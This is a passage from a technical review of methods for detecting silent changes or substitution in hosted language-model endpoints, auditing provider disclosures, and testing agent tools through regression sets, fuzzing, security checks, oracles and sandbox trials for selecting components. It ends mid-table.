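The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first three rows come from tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, and B3IT's from a similar test on nine. Log-probability tracking is cheap partly because it collects samples slowly. Its $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so a sample of ten takes ten hours, whereas B3IT's $2.20 pays for a complete check every hour. MET did better in the later test when the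 researchers ran it at temperature zero, reaching an AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year. Log-probability tracking and B3IT are both cheap enough that cost is no longer a good reason not to monitor an endpoint.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

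This strict rule probably missed many small changes, so the count is best read as a lower bound on detectable shifts. It is a poor estimate of how often models get worse because some of the 37 may have been harmless. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change to the software that converts text into tokens.

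Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rates also differed. The seven providers that mainly host open-weight models had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. xAI, OpenAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. Public weights therefore offer little assurance that a hosted copy will stay the same, since the host still chooses the compression, software and settings.

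In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from the providers, outsiders cannot tell what most of the changes were.

### Whether the endpoint serves the advertised model

A change detector answers only one of three questions a user might have about an endpoint:

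| Question | What the user compares |
|---|---|
| Has the endpoint changed? | Its replies now with its own earlier replies |
| Does it serve the advertised model? | Its replies with those of a trusted copy of that model |
| Does it still do the user's task? | Its results on that task with the results the user needs |

Any combination of answers is possible, and only the third comparison measures capability. A host that has served a cheaper model since the first day will never trigger a change detector. A provider that replaces a model with a better one will trigger it, though the user's results may improve. An endpoint can serve exactly the advertised model and still fail at the task because the host has added an interfering system prompt.

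*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier audits that suggest model substitution is a real problem. MET flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models as differing from the reference, and another team found that 45.8% of 24 reseller endpoints failed an identity check. One reseller had sold GLM-4-9B, a small model, as GPT-5. But a difference from the reference doesn't prove substitution, because an honest host may run the same model with different settings. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues added system prompts to five genuine models, MET wrongly rejected them 67% of the time.

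A proposed alternative test identifies a model by its choice of tools. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as calendar tools from different companies, and records which one the model calls. The choices over 20 situations, with 50 requests each, form a fingerprint that a system prompt disturbs much less. Like MET, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, but it wrongly rejected only 7% of the genuine models with added prompts. The fingerprint is also useful to agent builders because it measures something an agent does, though it doesn't measure how well the model uses the tools.

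A host can also substitute another model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and notes that it can result from misconfiguration or cost control as well as deceit. To detect it, *API-TAIL* (2026) runs the advertised model locally and measures how unlikely that model would be to write each reply. Differences in an honest host's settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the method first finds the single temperature that best centres them. It then counts the replies that are still highly atypical and compares that number with the most that an honest host would normally produce.

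An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints the researchers judged to be serving the advertised model. When they swapped in another model's replies to 10% of the requests, the method detected the mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test setting. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the mixture, even with 400 requests. The method requires the advertised model's weights, so users can't apply it to closed models.

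### What providers disclose

If providers published what they were serving, users would have less need to infer it. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host other companies' models. All nine developers put version identifiers in at least some model names, and seven of them publish quantitative safety results. Only five document a name that a user can pin to one version, and only two publish a central list showing which version each general name, or alias, currently points to.

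None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the published evaluation. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, discusses `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but does not connect either to `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, a dated version offered in OpenAI's API. Anthropic came closest by naming an exact version in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, but users still have to trust that the API serves that version.

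Of the seven hosts, only Together AI states how much it has compressed each model. Since one host can disclose this, the others seem to have chosen not to. Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or competing uses, which may discourage outsiders from checking. One person did the scoring, and a second reviewed the evidence without rescoring. A low score means the documentation lacks something, but the company may still keep careful internal records.

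Abraham and Bucknall suggest that regulators base disclosure requirements on the kind of change. A large shift in capability would require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would require a logged notice. Their thresholds are only illustrations, and a provider could tune its model to stay within them on the reference tests.

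### Identifying the configuration that was tested

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a test result is reusable only if a later reader can recover the exact system it describes, meaning the whole configuration of weights, prompts, filters, settings, software and hardware. If the same name leads to different configurations at different times, the original finding may have been true, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the endpoint they are using. A failed replication may then also be due to a change in the system.

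OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, a code returned with some API replies, is of limited use for detecting model changes because one model name can return many different codes. OpenAI documented it as identifying the configuration behind a reply. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026 and collected 69,600 fingerprints. The dated version `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` returned 129 different codes, the most common of which came with 10.2% of its replies, and the most stable of the six names returned 37.

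These results show that the fingerprint is not a stable label, but they are weak evidence that the models' behaviour changed. OpenAI does not explain exactly what the fingerprint covers, and many configurations may give practically the same replies. Log-probability tracking had found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025, which suggests that a new fingerprint often makes little difference. However, that was an earlier period, and that method would not distinguish constant rotation among configurations from background noise. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint field as deprecated.

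Ristea and Mavroudis describe two better options. In cryptographic attestation, the provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each reply together with a record of the configuration, so any change to the configuration changes the record. This gives strong evidence even when a provider wants to hide an update, but it requires the provider's cooperation and hardware support that most hosts lack. Behavioural fingerprinting, which includes the methods above, needs no cooperation, but a provider who recognises the test prompts can keep the answers to them constant. A user can make that harder by keeping some prompts private and replacing them from time to time.

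### Regression sets and acceptance gates

A user has to test an endpoint on a task to find out whether it still does that task. A regression set is a fixed collection of test queries, each with a pass condition, that the user reruns whenever something may have changed. An acceptance gate is a rule that blocks a new version unless its results meet set thresholds.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends grouping queries by risk and setting a threshold for each group, because a good average can hide a serious failure. In its example for an assistant that writes server code, more than 95% of database tasks must pass their tests, 100% of structured outputs must have the right format, and there must be no security violations. In a small manual trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, code for databases and authentication stayed mostly stable between models, while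 tasks that required output in JSON, a strict data format, often broke. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. The researchers suspect that the model changed without notice, but with three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness could easily explain the difference.

Comparing results query by query makes a regression set more sensitive. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies a version of McNemar's test, which ignores every query whose result stayed the same. Suppose a model passed 90 of 100 queries before an update and 82 after it, with 10 queries going from pass to fail and 2 from fail to pass. If the update had made no difference, each of the 12 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of 10 or more failures is

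$$\frac{\binom{12}{10} + \binom{12}{11} + \binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}} = \frac{79}{4{,}096} \approx 1.9\%.$$

Comparing only the two totals gives about 5%, which is much less convincing. The 12 changes by themselves don't prove an update, because some answers flip between runs of an unchanged model.

A gate works best when the user decides when to upgrade, for instance from one dated version to the next. If the provider changes the model behind an existing name, the new version is already answering the agent's requests before any test can run. The gate can then only raise an alarm and switch the agent to a fallback, such as another provider's model. A sensible setup runs a cheap change detector every hour and the full regression set whenever the detector reports a possible change. As with remote tools, the full set still needs to run on a schedule too, since a detector that examines only the first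 token could miss a change that appears later in a reply.

Regression sets also miss faults that affect few requests. If a routing error affects 1% of requests, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 test queries will encounter it. At 16%, the rate in Anthropic's worst hour, that chance falls to 3%, but a query that reaches a faulty server may still pass.

More fundamentally, a regression set covers only the situations its author thought of. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026. One was a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of replies. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop. Another was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions left idle for more than an hour.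 Code reviews and automated tests missed it, and a regression set that starts a new session for every query would never have triggered it.

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, so monitoring the model's endpoint would not have detected them. Builders therefore need to run the regression set through the complete agent as well as on the model alone. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic credited users' reports with helping it find the faults. Builders can also use such reports by turning each confirmed failure into a new test query.

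## Tests that search one tool for failures

A tester can use a tool's description to find test queries that a builder might not think of. The description states what the tool should accept and do, so the tester can write inputs that ought to work, run the tool on them and compare the results with the description. The weather tool described earlier takes "a city name or zip code", so it needs at least one test with each. The word "current" in its description suggests a third test, which compares the time of the reading with the current time.

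Software engineers already do this with machine-readable specifications. QuickREST and Schemathesis, which *MCPGuard* (2026) gives as examples, generate test inputs for web services from their published schemas. But schemas leave out most of what a caller needs to know. In the SilentProbe study, Li and colleagues audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API specifications and found that only 15.2% had any constraint that a program could check, such as a list of permitted values. Providers state the other constraints in prose, if at all, so a person or a language model has to turn them into tests.

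### Rewording a request to see if the answer changes

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) was the first automated method for testing the documentation of agent tools. It adapts fuzzing, in which a program sends software many generated inputs to find some that break it. Its inputs are requests that a user might type, and an agent must turn each one into a tool call. This tests the description along with the code, because the agent relies on the description to write the call.

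ToolFuzz looks for crashes and for plausible wrong answers. To find crashes, it generates varied argument values, partly from a library of realistic made-up data, and uses a language model to write natural requests. It records a failure if the tool raises an error while the agent is handling a request, so it doesn't need to judge the answer.

Wrong answers take more work:

1. A language model writes a request with blanks in it, such as a type of venue and a city, and fills each blank with synonyms. "SF", "San Francisco" and "San Francisco CA" all go in the same blank.
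2. The agent handles every version, and ToolFuzz records the arguments it passes to the tool and the outputs it gets back.
3. ToolFuzz checks whether the arguments are identical across the versions. If they differ, the description may not have made clear what the tool expects.
4. It checks whether the outputs are identical.
5. A language model answers the same requests, and ToolFuzz takes the majority answer. A model then rates how similar the agent's answers are to it on a scale from 1 to 10, with 5 as the threshold.

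ToolFuzz reports a failure only if all three checks fail. This reduces false alarms, such as when a tool's output legitimately changes from minute to minute, but ToolFuzz will miss a tool that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a request. Milev and colleagues say they added the comparison with the majority answer partly to catch such cases, but requiring a third check to fail can only remove reports.

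The researchers tested ToolFuzz on 32 public tools from LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, and on 35 tools they wrote themselves. As baselines, they prompted GPT-4o to write requests that would make a tool fail. One baseline used only the tool's name and documentation, and the other also used its source code. A model judged whether the baselines' requests had led to wrong answers, using only the request and the answer. The researchers then checked every reported wrong answer by hand.

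| Method | Requests tried for crashes | Distinct crash errors | Requests tried for wrong answers | Reported wrong answers | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with documentation | 28,824 | 38 | 7,308 | 124 | 11 |
| Prompting with documentation and code | 20,440 | 42 | 9,701 | 178 | 15 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 41 | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 |

When testing for crashes, ToolFuzz found about as many distinct errors as the baselines with a small fraction of the requests. The methods also found different kinds of errors. ToolFuzz found failed web requests in 8 LangChain tools, compared with 5 and 4 for the two baselines, but it found errors in parsing output in only 3, compared with 9 and 10.

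ToolFuzz was much better at finding wrong answers, although 46% of its reports were false alarms. The 622 confirmed failures are individual requests, many of them probably rewordings of each other, so there are probably fewer separate faults. Nobody checked the requests that ToolFuzz didn't report, so these figures don't show how many wrong answers it missed.

One confirmed failure involved a tool for searching PubMed, a database of medical papers. The request was for cancer papers from 2020 about RNA technology, but the tool returned a paper from September 2024 because the agent had put "2020" among its search terms. The tool's code already supported PubMed's syntax for publication dates, but its short description didn't mention it. Once Milev and colleagues added the syntax to the description, the agent wrote a correct query and got a paper from November 2020.

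They also had a language model rewrite descriptions using the failed requests. On a set of file management tasks, an agent using a command-line tool completed 21.5% with the original description, 25.4% with one rewritten from the old text alone, and 30.4% with one rewritten using the failed requests. With two other sets of tools, the failed requests added about three to four points over rewriting from the text alone. These are small gains on old models, but they support the earlier point that a rewrite needs information from outside the description.

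Later work extended the approach to other faults. *TAI3*, for example, also generates tasks from tool documentation, but searches for cases where the agent misinterprets what the user wants.

### Separating the agent's mistakes from the API's

When an agent gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in its call or in the tool. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) separates the two by running every test twice. The framework takes the specification of a REST API, a common kind of web interface for business software, and turns each operation into an agent tool. A language model generates test inputs, some with only the required arguments, some with all the arguments and some with a selection. Another model turns each input into a request in ordinary English.

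The framework then sends the original input directly to the API and gives the English request to an agent, which has to choose between that tool and ten similar ones. If the direct call works and the agent's call doesn't, the problem is in the description or the agent.

The team tested 88 operations from three business applications. The table shows how often each error occurred in the 629 test cases whose English requests most accurately reflected the inputs. A case can contain several errors.

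| Stage | Error | Mistral-Large | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | Wrong tool | 3% | 1% |
| | Repeated calls without progress | 2% | 3% |
| Writing the arguments | Wrong value | 18% | 44% |
| | Wrong data type | 20% | 45% |
| | Missing argument | 9% | 19% |
| | Invented or misnamed argument | 1% | 8% |
| Reading the output | Unreadable output | 4% | 2% |
| | Output too long for the model | 1% | 0% |
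| Running the tool | Access refused | 1% | 1% |
| | Server failure | 1% | 1% |
| | **No error** | **53%** | **35%** |

Nearly all of the errors were in the arguments. Some may have been harmless, since passing "John Doe" instead of "john doe" counts as a wrong value. Both models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

When Bandlamudi and colleagues tested Mistral-Large on 134 cases, adding one example input to each tool description raised the share of error-free cases from 11% to 76%. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Hasan and colleagues, in which removing examples made no significant difference. One likely reason is that Bandlamudi and colleagues generated the examples with the same technique as the test inputs, so an example could show the model almost exactly what the test required. Their test also used business APIs with up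 to 16 arguments, which may need examples more than a share price tool does.

The wording of the requests also mattered. When a request stiffly listed each argument and its value, 92% of cases were free of errors, compared with 65% for the most natural-sounding requests. A tester who generates requests from a schema without making them sound natural will therefore underestimate the error rate.

Comparing the agent's call with a direct call to the API works well for finding the agent's mistakes, but does not reliably find the API's. If the API ignores an argument, both calls can return the same wrong result, and the test passes.

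### Checking whether a tool keeps to its limits

Descriptions also state or imply what a tool will refuse to do. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that derives security checks from this information. A tool's schema may list both a file path and a web address as plain text, so a language model reads the description to identify what each argument represents, then matches it to some of 74 prepared checks. For a file path, one check is that the tool opens only files inside its permitted folder.

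ToFu then generates inputs that test those limits and runs each tool for 60 seconds, at a median of more than 40 calls per second. On Python servers, it monitors which files the tool opens, which commands it runs and which addresses it contacts. It can't monitor these operations on JavaScript servers, so there it mostly checks whether the tool accepts an input it should have rejected. ToFu doesn't use the language model to judge the results.

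ToFu ran on 273 public MCP servers with 3,405 tools and reported 508 possible bugs. Manual review rejected 103 and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 verified bugs in 118 servers.

| Kind of bug | Number | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returned part of its input without making it safe to display |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool accepted a file path outside the permitted area |
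| Log injection | 58 | Text from the caller could create misleading log entries |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The tool accepted a network address that should have been off limits |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool exposed data it should have kept private |
| Command injection | 3 | Input that should have been plain data could run as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool didn't clean up after itself |

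The clearest cases of tools exceeding their stated limits involve files. Ananto and colleagues report that a tool described as limited to a workspace may still reach files outside it. In another case, a provider described an argument as "The URL of the webpage to screenshot", but the tool also accepted addresses of files on the server's own disk. The schema did not rule this out and the calls completed normally, so the behavior conflicted only with the word "webpage" in the description.

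Most of the 253 bugs do not contradict a tool's description in this way. Reflected output and log injection make up 173 of them, and few providers would think to mention either in a description. Even for path traversal, the permitted folder came from the test configuration, not the tool's description. The total is still good evidence that many tools handle unexpected input badly.

The descriptions still helped the search. When the researchers removed the matching step and kept only the checks that run on every call, path traversal reports fell from about 100 to zero. Running all 74 checks on every tool more than doubled the total number of reports, but over 90% of the reports on tools that only this version flagged were false. A tool's purpose determines whether an action is a fault, so running a script is a serious bug in a note-taking tool but expected in a script runner.

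The 3,405 figure overstates how much ToFu tested, because only about 1,500 tools ran in each of three repeat runs. ToFu called all 123 tools on one server, but only one ever succeeded because the others needed a login. Of the 1,404 servers with tools, the 273 were those that the team could install and get at least one successful call from.

Ananto and colleagues ran ToolFuzz on the same servers with a cheaper model. ToolFuzz reported possible failures in 237 tools on 92 servers, 56 of which ToFu had also flagged. The small overlap is unsurprising because ToolFuzz tests whether an agent can use a tool properly, while ToFu tests whether the tool enforces limits.

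These searches need a sandbox. During the ToFu tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions it didn't own, and a third started processes without limit.

### The oracle problem

ToFu can detect a failure without knowing the correct output, because a tool that accesses files outside its folder has failed whatever it returns. Most claims are harder to test. A description may say that a tool returns the current temperature in New York, but it doesn't give the temperature to check the result against. Software engineers call the method for deciding whether a result is correct an oracle. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) defines the oracle problem as determining the correct expected outcome for a test.

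The tester should take the expected results from the tool's description or another source before looking at the tool's output. Recording what the tool does today and treating it as correct helps detect later changes, but it turns existing faults into expected results. Language models that write tests from code tend to do the same. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which tests generated from faulty code found about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise.

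An imaginary currency tool shows how the possible oracles differ. Its description is "Convert an amount between two currencies at the published rate for a given date," but its code always uses today's rate. A tester asks for the value of 100 euros in dollars on 3 March, when the published rate was 1.10. Today's rate is 1.20, so the tool returns 120 instead of 110.

| Oracle | What the tester does | Result |
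|---|---|---|
| Crash | Checks that the call finishes without an error | Pass |
| Schema | Checks that the result is a number | Pass |
| Repeated query | Sends the same request again | Pass, 120 both times |
| Reworded query | Asks what €100 "would have bought in dollars" that day | Pass, 120 again |
| Related query | Doubles the amount | Pass, 240 |
| Related query | Asks about a date when the rate was 1.05 | Fail, still 120 |
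| Known answer | Looks up the published rate for 3 March | Fail, should be 110 |
| Model opinion | Asks a language model whether 120 is right | Probably a pass, since 120 is plausible |

Crash and schema checks take few resources to run and are rarely wrong when they report a fault, so a tester should always run them. However, they miss any failure that looks like a success. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) includes five reported issues in which a tool logged an operation as successful without producing the intended effect.

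A stricter schema lets software catch more errors. Li and colleagues sent deliberately altered inputs to vendors' live services. When the relevant constraint was in the schema, all 111 bad inputs produced an error. When it was only in the prose, 44 of 61 failed silently. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, whose gateway carried the requests and whose validator raised 110 of the 111 errors. The result therefore shows what a validator can do with a good schema, but it is not evidence that the vendors themselves check more carefully.

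Repeating a query finds only intermittent faults. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) gave agents an API with persistent faults. Seven open models reported wrong counts in 74.0% of normal runs and in 74.4% of runs where the software sent every call twice.

Rewording finds some more faults, mainly unclear descriptions like PubMed's, but an inconsistency isn't always an error. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers manually reviewed 967 cases in which a language model's answers broke an expected relation between inputs, and only 62% on average were real faults. Those models were tested without tools, but ToolFuzz's 46% false alarm rate suggests a similar problem.

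Related queries are the most useful option when nobody knows the answer. The technical name is metamorphic testing, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes as checking how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. Dip and colleagues use an exact relation for tools that count records. If $A$ and $B$ are two conditions and $N$ is the count the tool returns, then

$$N(A \land B) + N(A \land \neg B) = N(A).$$

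Suppose a catalogue has 100 liver samples. The tool's counts for human and non-human liver samples should add up to 100. If the tool ignores the species condition, it returns 100 for both, and the sum of 200 reveals the fault. This test relies on every record having a species, because a sample with that field blank may appear in neither count.

Dip and colleagues also sent plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, to 15 public research APIs. Eleven of the APIs silently mishandled at least one mistake, and one count was 691 times too large. Another check changes a filter's value and tests whether the count changes, much like changing the date in the currency example. It caught 26 of 28 ignored filters.

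A tester has to choose relations that the fault would break, as the two related queries in the table show, but some faults break none of them. Li and colleagues had agents search for certified pre-owned cars with a service whose description mentioned only "used or new". In all 23 attempts, the agent requested used cars and got plausible results for the wrong category. The service had answered the request it received, so comparing its responses with each other couldn't reveal the problem.

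Known answers are the strongest oracle for factual claims, but someone has to find them, and those for live data go out of date. For the currency tool, historical rates are easy to look up and don't change. For a weather tool, the tester could compare the tool's temperature with a nearby station's reading from the same time, allowing a few degrees of difference. Test dates also need to be chosen carefully, because the faulty currency tool would have passed if the rate on 3 March had equaled today's.

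Asking a model to judge the results is the easiest oracle to apply to any tool. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a prompt that has an agent call every tool on an MCP server with realistic inputs, then mark each one as pass or fail. This should catch tools that don't work at all, but the faulty currency converter would probably pass. A model judges much better with evidence. When Dip and colleagues let a judge model block suspect results, agents still gave wrong counts in 70.8% of runs, but this fell to 6.1% when the judge could also see the results of the counting check.

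The oracles in the currency table check only the tool's answers, so they would miss an undeclared side effect. Detecting one requires monitoring the tool's files and network traffic, as ToFu does on Python servers.

### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

Confirmed failures from these searches show that a tool can fail, and usually how. They don't show how often it will fail for a particular agent, because the search concentrates on inputs likely to cause trouble. Let $w(q)$ be the share of an agent's ordinary requests that are of kind $q$, and $f(q)$ the tool's failure rate on them. The failure rate in ordinary use is

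$$\sum_q w(q)\, f(q).$$

A search can find kinds of request for which $f(q)$ is high, but it does not measure $w(q)$. The faulty currency tool gives wrong answers for almost every past date and right ones for today. If 2% of a travel agent's requests concern past dates, the tool will succeed about 98% of the time. The same tool would be nearly useless to an accountant who converts old invoices.

For the same reason, ToolFuzz's 622 confirmed failures in 2,521 requests don't mean that a quarter of ordinary requests would fail. Bandlamudi and colleagues report success rates, but a model generated their requests from schemas, and the rates varied widely with how natural the requests sounded.

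How much one failure matters depends on the provider's claim. If the claim is that a tool never leaves its workspace, a single confirmed exception refutes it, however unusual the input. One bad forecast is only weak evidence against a claim that a tool gives accurate forecasts.

A search can miss failures, so finding none is weaker evidence than finding one. ToFu's three repeat runs reported 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. When Ananto and colleagues extended the search to 24 hours on 34 servers, they confirmed 22 bugs that the 60-second runs had missed, some of which took more than an hour to appear.

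## Sandbox trials that decide which components an agent gets

Searching one tool for failures can take thousands of calls, which is too many for someone with a hundred tools to choose from. A sandbox trial runs a component on only a few test queries in an isolated setting, and the result determines whether the working agent gets that component.

*Automated Composition of Agents* (Yuan, Pahwa and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes a system built at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that automatically chooses an agent's components. The system, called a composer, takes a task description, a budget and an inventory of components with prices, and returns the set of components that the agent will use.

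### From a task description to a set of tools

The composer works in five steps:

1. A language model turns the task description into at most six skills. For each skill it writes a short description, an importance weight from 1 to 10, and some test queries. Each query comes with a reference plan, which is a brief list of the steps an agent should take to answer it.
2. For each skill, the composer retrieves the ten components whose descriptions match it best.
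3. It takes the skills in turn, gives the first candidate to an agent, and has the agent attempt the test queries.
4. A judge, also a language model, reads the record and marks the component as helpful, unhelpful or broken.
5. The composer adds up the weights of the skills that the component helped with and that no earlier purchase covers, and divides the sum by the component's price. If the result reaches a threshold, it buys the component and moves on to the next uncovered skill. Otherwise it tries the next candidate.

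For one benchmark of general assistant tasks, the model produced skills such as "Web Research", with queries that asked for the population of Tokyo and Apple's latest share price. Yuan and colleagues report using two queries per skill, although their prompt asks for three. With six skills, a full trial of one tool takes 12 queries. If the ten candidates for each skill were all different and the composer tried every one, it would need 720 agent runs. The composer avoids most of these runs because it stops testing for a skill once a component covers it, and it drops broken components immediately. The trials still take 10 to 30 minutes.

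Tool prices are rough estimates for 5,000 uses. Each use adds about 200 tokens of schema to the model's input, or a million tokens in total, which cost $3 at Claude's price. A paid API adds $5, so a paid tool costs $8, and tools that are free up to a limit cost $5. The budget covers only the tools that the composer buys, not the agent runs and judgements in the trials.

### A threshold that rises as the money runs out

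A composer that bought every helpful tool could spend its budget before it reached the best ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore use a rule that Chakrabarty, Zhou and Lukose, in *Budget Constrained Bidding in Keyword Auctions and Online Knapsack Problems*, devised for advertisers who bid on search keywords. It addresses the online knapsack problem, in which items arrive one at a time and the buyer must accept or reject each one without knowing what comes next. The buyer accepts an item only if its value per dollar is at least

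$$\Psi(z) = \left(\frac{Ue}{L}\right)^{z}\frac{L}{e},$$

where $z$ is the fraction of the budget already spent, $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest possible values per dollar, and $e \approx 2.718$. The threshold starts below $L$ and rises to $U$ when the money is gone.

The composer sets $L$ to 1 divided by the highest price, which is the value per dollar of the most expensive tool if it covers only a skill of weight 1. It sets $U$ to the sum of all the weights divided by the lowest price. If prices run from $3 to $8 and the weights add up to 24, then $L = 1/8 = 0.125$ and $U = 24/3 = 8$. With a budget of $30, the threshold rises as follows.

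| Already spent | Threshold | Weight a $3 tool must cover | Weight an $8 tool must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| $8 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $16 | 0.72 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| $24 | 2.85 | 8.6 | Over budget |

At the start, any tool that helps with any skill meets the threshold, because the smallest weight is 1. If six skills had a weight of 4 each, the composer would keep buying $3 tools that covered one new skill until it had spent almost $20. In the main tool experiments, it spent only $6 to $14 of the $30. The threshold therefore probably rejected few tools that the judge had passed, and most of the selection came from the judge and the rule against covering a skill twice.

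Chakrabarty and colleagues proved that their rule always gets at least $1/(\ln(U/L)+1)$ of the value that a buyer with perfect foresight could get. In the example, $\ln 64 + 1 \approx 5.16$, so the guaranteed share is about 19%. The proof assumes that every item costs far less than the budget. Lechowicz, Sengupta and colleagues (2023), in *Time Fairness in Online Knapsack Problems*, call this assumption necessary for a meaningful result. An $8 tool uses 27% of a $30 budget and 80% of a $10 one, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the composer.

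The rule can do badly when items are large relative to the budget. Suppose the budget is $10, and the composer first tests a $3 tool that covers one skill of weight 1. It buys the tool because the value per dollar, 1/3, is well above 0.05. If the next tool costs $8 and covers all the other skills, with a total weight of 23, the composer can't afford it with the remaining $7. It ends up with a value of 1 instead of 23.

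The proof also assumes that each item has a fixed value and that values add up. The composer departs from this slightly by giving no credit for a skill it has already covered. More importantly, a tool's contribution to an agent's success rate depends on which other tools the agent has. One tool may need another's output, and an extra tool can distract the model, as Liu and colleagues found when they added tools to servers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge such interactions but test components one at a time, and suggest testing combinations in future work.

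The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a version of the problem with two extra constraints. One forbids selecting incompatible pairs, and the other requires including whatever a selected component depends on. Someone would first have to find the incompatible pairs, and an inventory of 120 tools has 7,140 possible pairs to check.

The composer's problem is also easier than the one the rule was designed for, in which an advertiser can't go back to an auction that has ended. The composer starts with a full list of candidates and prices and lacks only the test results, so it could test every candidate and then compute the best set. The threshold saves trials but risks buying a mediocre tool because it came up first.

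### What the judge sees

The judge's prompt for a tool contains the query, the reference plan, the tool's name and the agent's steps, but no reference answer. The judge may mark the tool helpful only if it helped the agent answer the query, and must mark it unhelpful if the agent managed without it. A tool counts as broken if it keeps returning errors after several attempts or could harm its environment.

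With this information the judge can detect that an agent called a tool and received something that looks like an answer, but it can check the answer only against its existing knowledge. A tool that returned an old population figure for Tokyo would probably pass. The weather tool that secretly stores its users' queries would probably pass too, because the agent's steps don't include what the tool's code does in the background.

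The test queries can also make a good tool look useless. The prompt asks for queries that an agent cannot answer without a tool, but the published examples include "What is the capital of Australia?" If the agent answers from memory, the judge may fail a good search tool. Another example asks the agent to convert a PDF document to a Word file but doesn't name a document. Problems like this may explain why the composer's published choices for the general assistant tasks include no tool for reading files, even though some of those tasks involve files and plain retrieval had picked such a tool.

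One "broken" verdict excludes a component from the rest of the selection. Yuan and colleagues added this rule because repeated tests of broken components slowed the composer down. The rule makes sense for a tool that no longer exists, but it also excludes a service tested during a ten-minute outage. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* uses a somewhat more lenient trial to admit MCP servers to its benchmark. If a call fails because of the agent's input, the agent may correct the input and retry up to twice.

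Short trials can also approve a tool that answers a handful of test queries but fails under a normal workload. For a benchmark of factual questions, the composer selected a free web search tool with severe usage limits from the inventory. In a published record from that benchmark, the agent needed to find the year Reinhold Rudenberg retired. The tool's rate limit blocked two requests, and the agent gave up.

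### Results with 120 tools

Yuan and colleagues compared the composer with three simpler ways to choose components. The first gives the agent everything in the inventory. The second, plain retrieval, takes the best-matching component for each skill. The third, which they call the offline knapsack, starts with the ten best matches for each skill and picks the set within the budget whose descriptions are most similar to the skills overall, with at least one component per skill. The offline knapsack is the fairest comparison because it uses the same kind of skills, candidates and budget as the composer but runs no trials.

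The tool inventory had 120 entries from the LangChain framework and ToolRet, a dataset for research on tool retrieval. The agents then attempted three benchmarks: GAIA (general assistant tasks), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and MedQA (questions from US medical licensing exams). For two further tests, the composer assembled teams of agents to help simulated customers with travel and mortgages. The table gives the success rates with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The small budget was $10 for tools and $3 for teams, and the large one was $30 and $6.

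| Task | Everything | Plain retrieval | Small budget, no trials | Small budget, trials | Large budget, no trials | Large budget, trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
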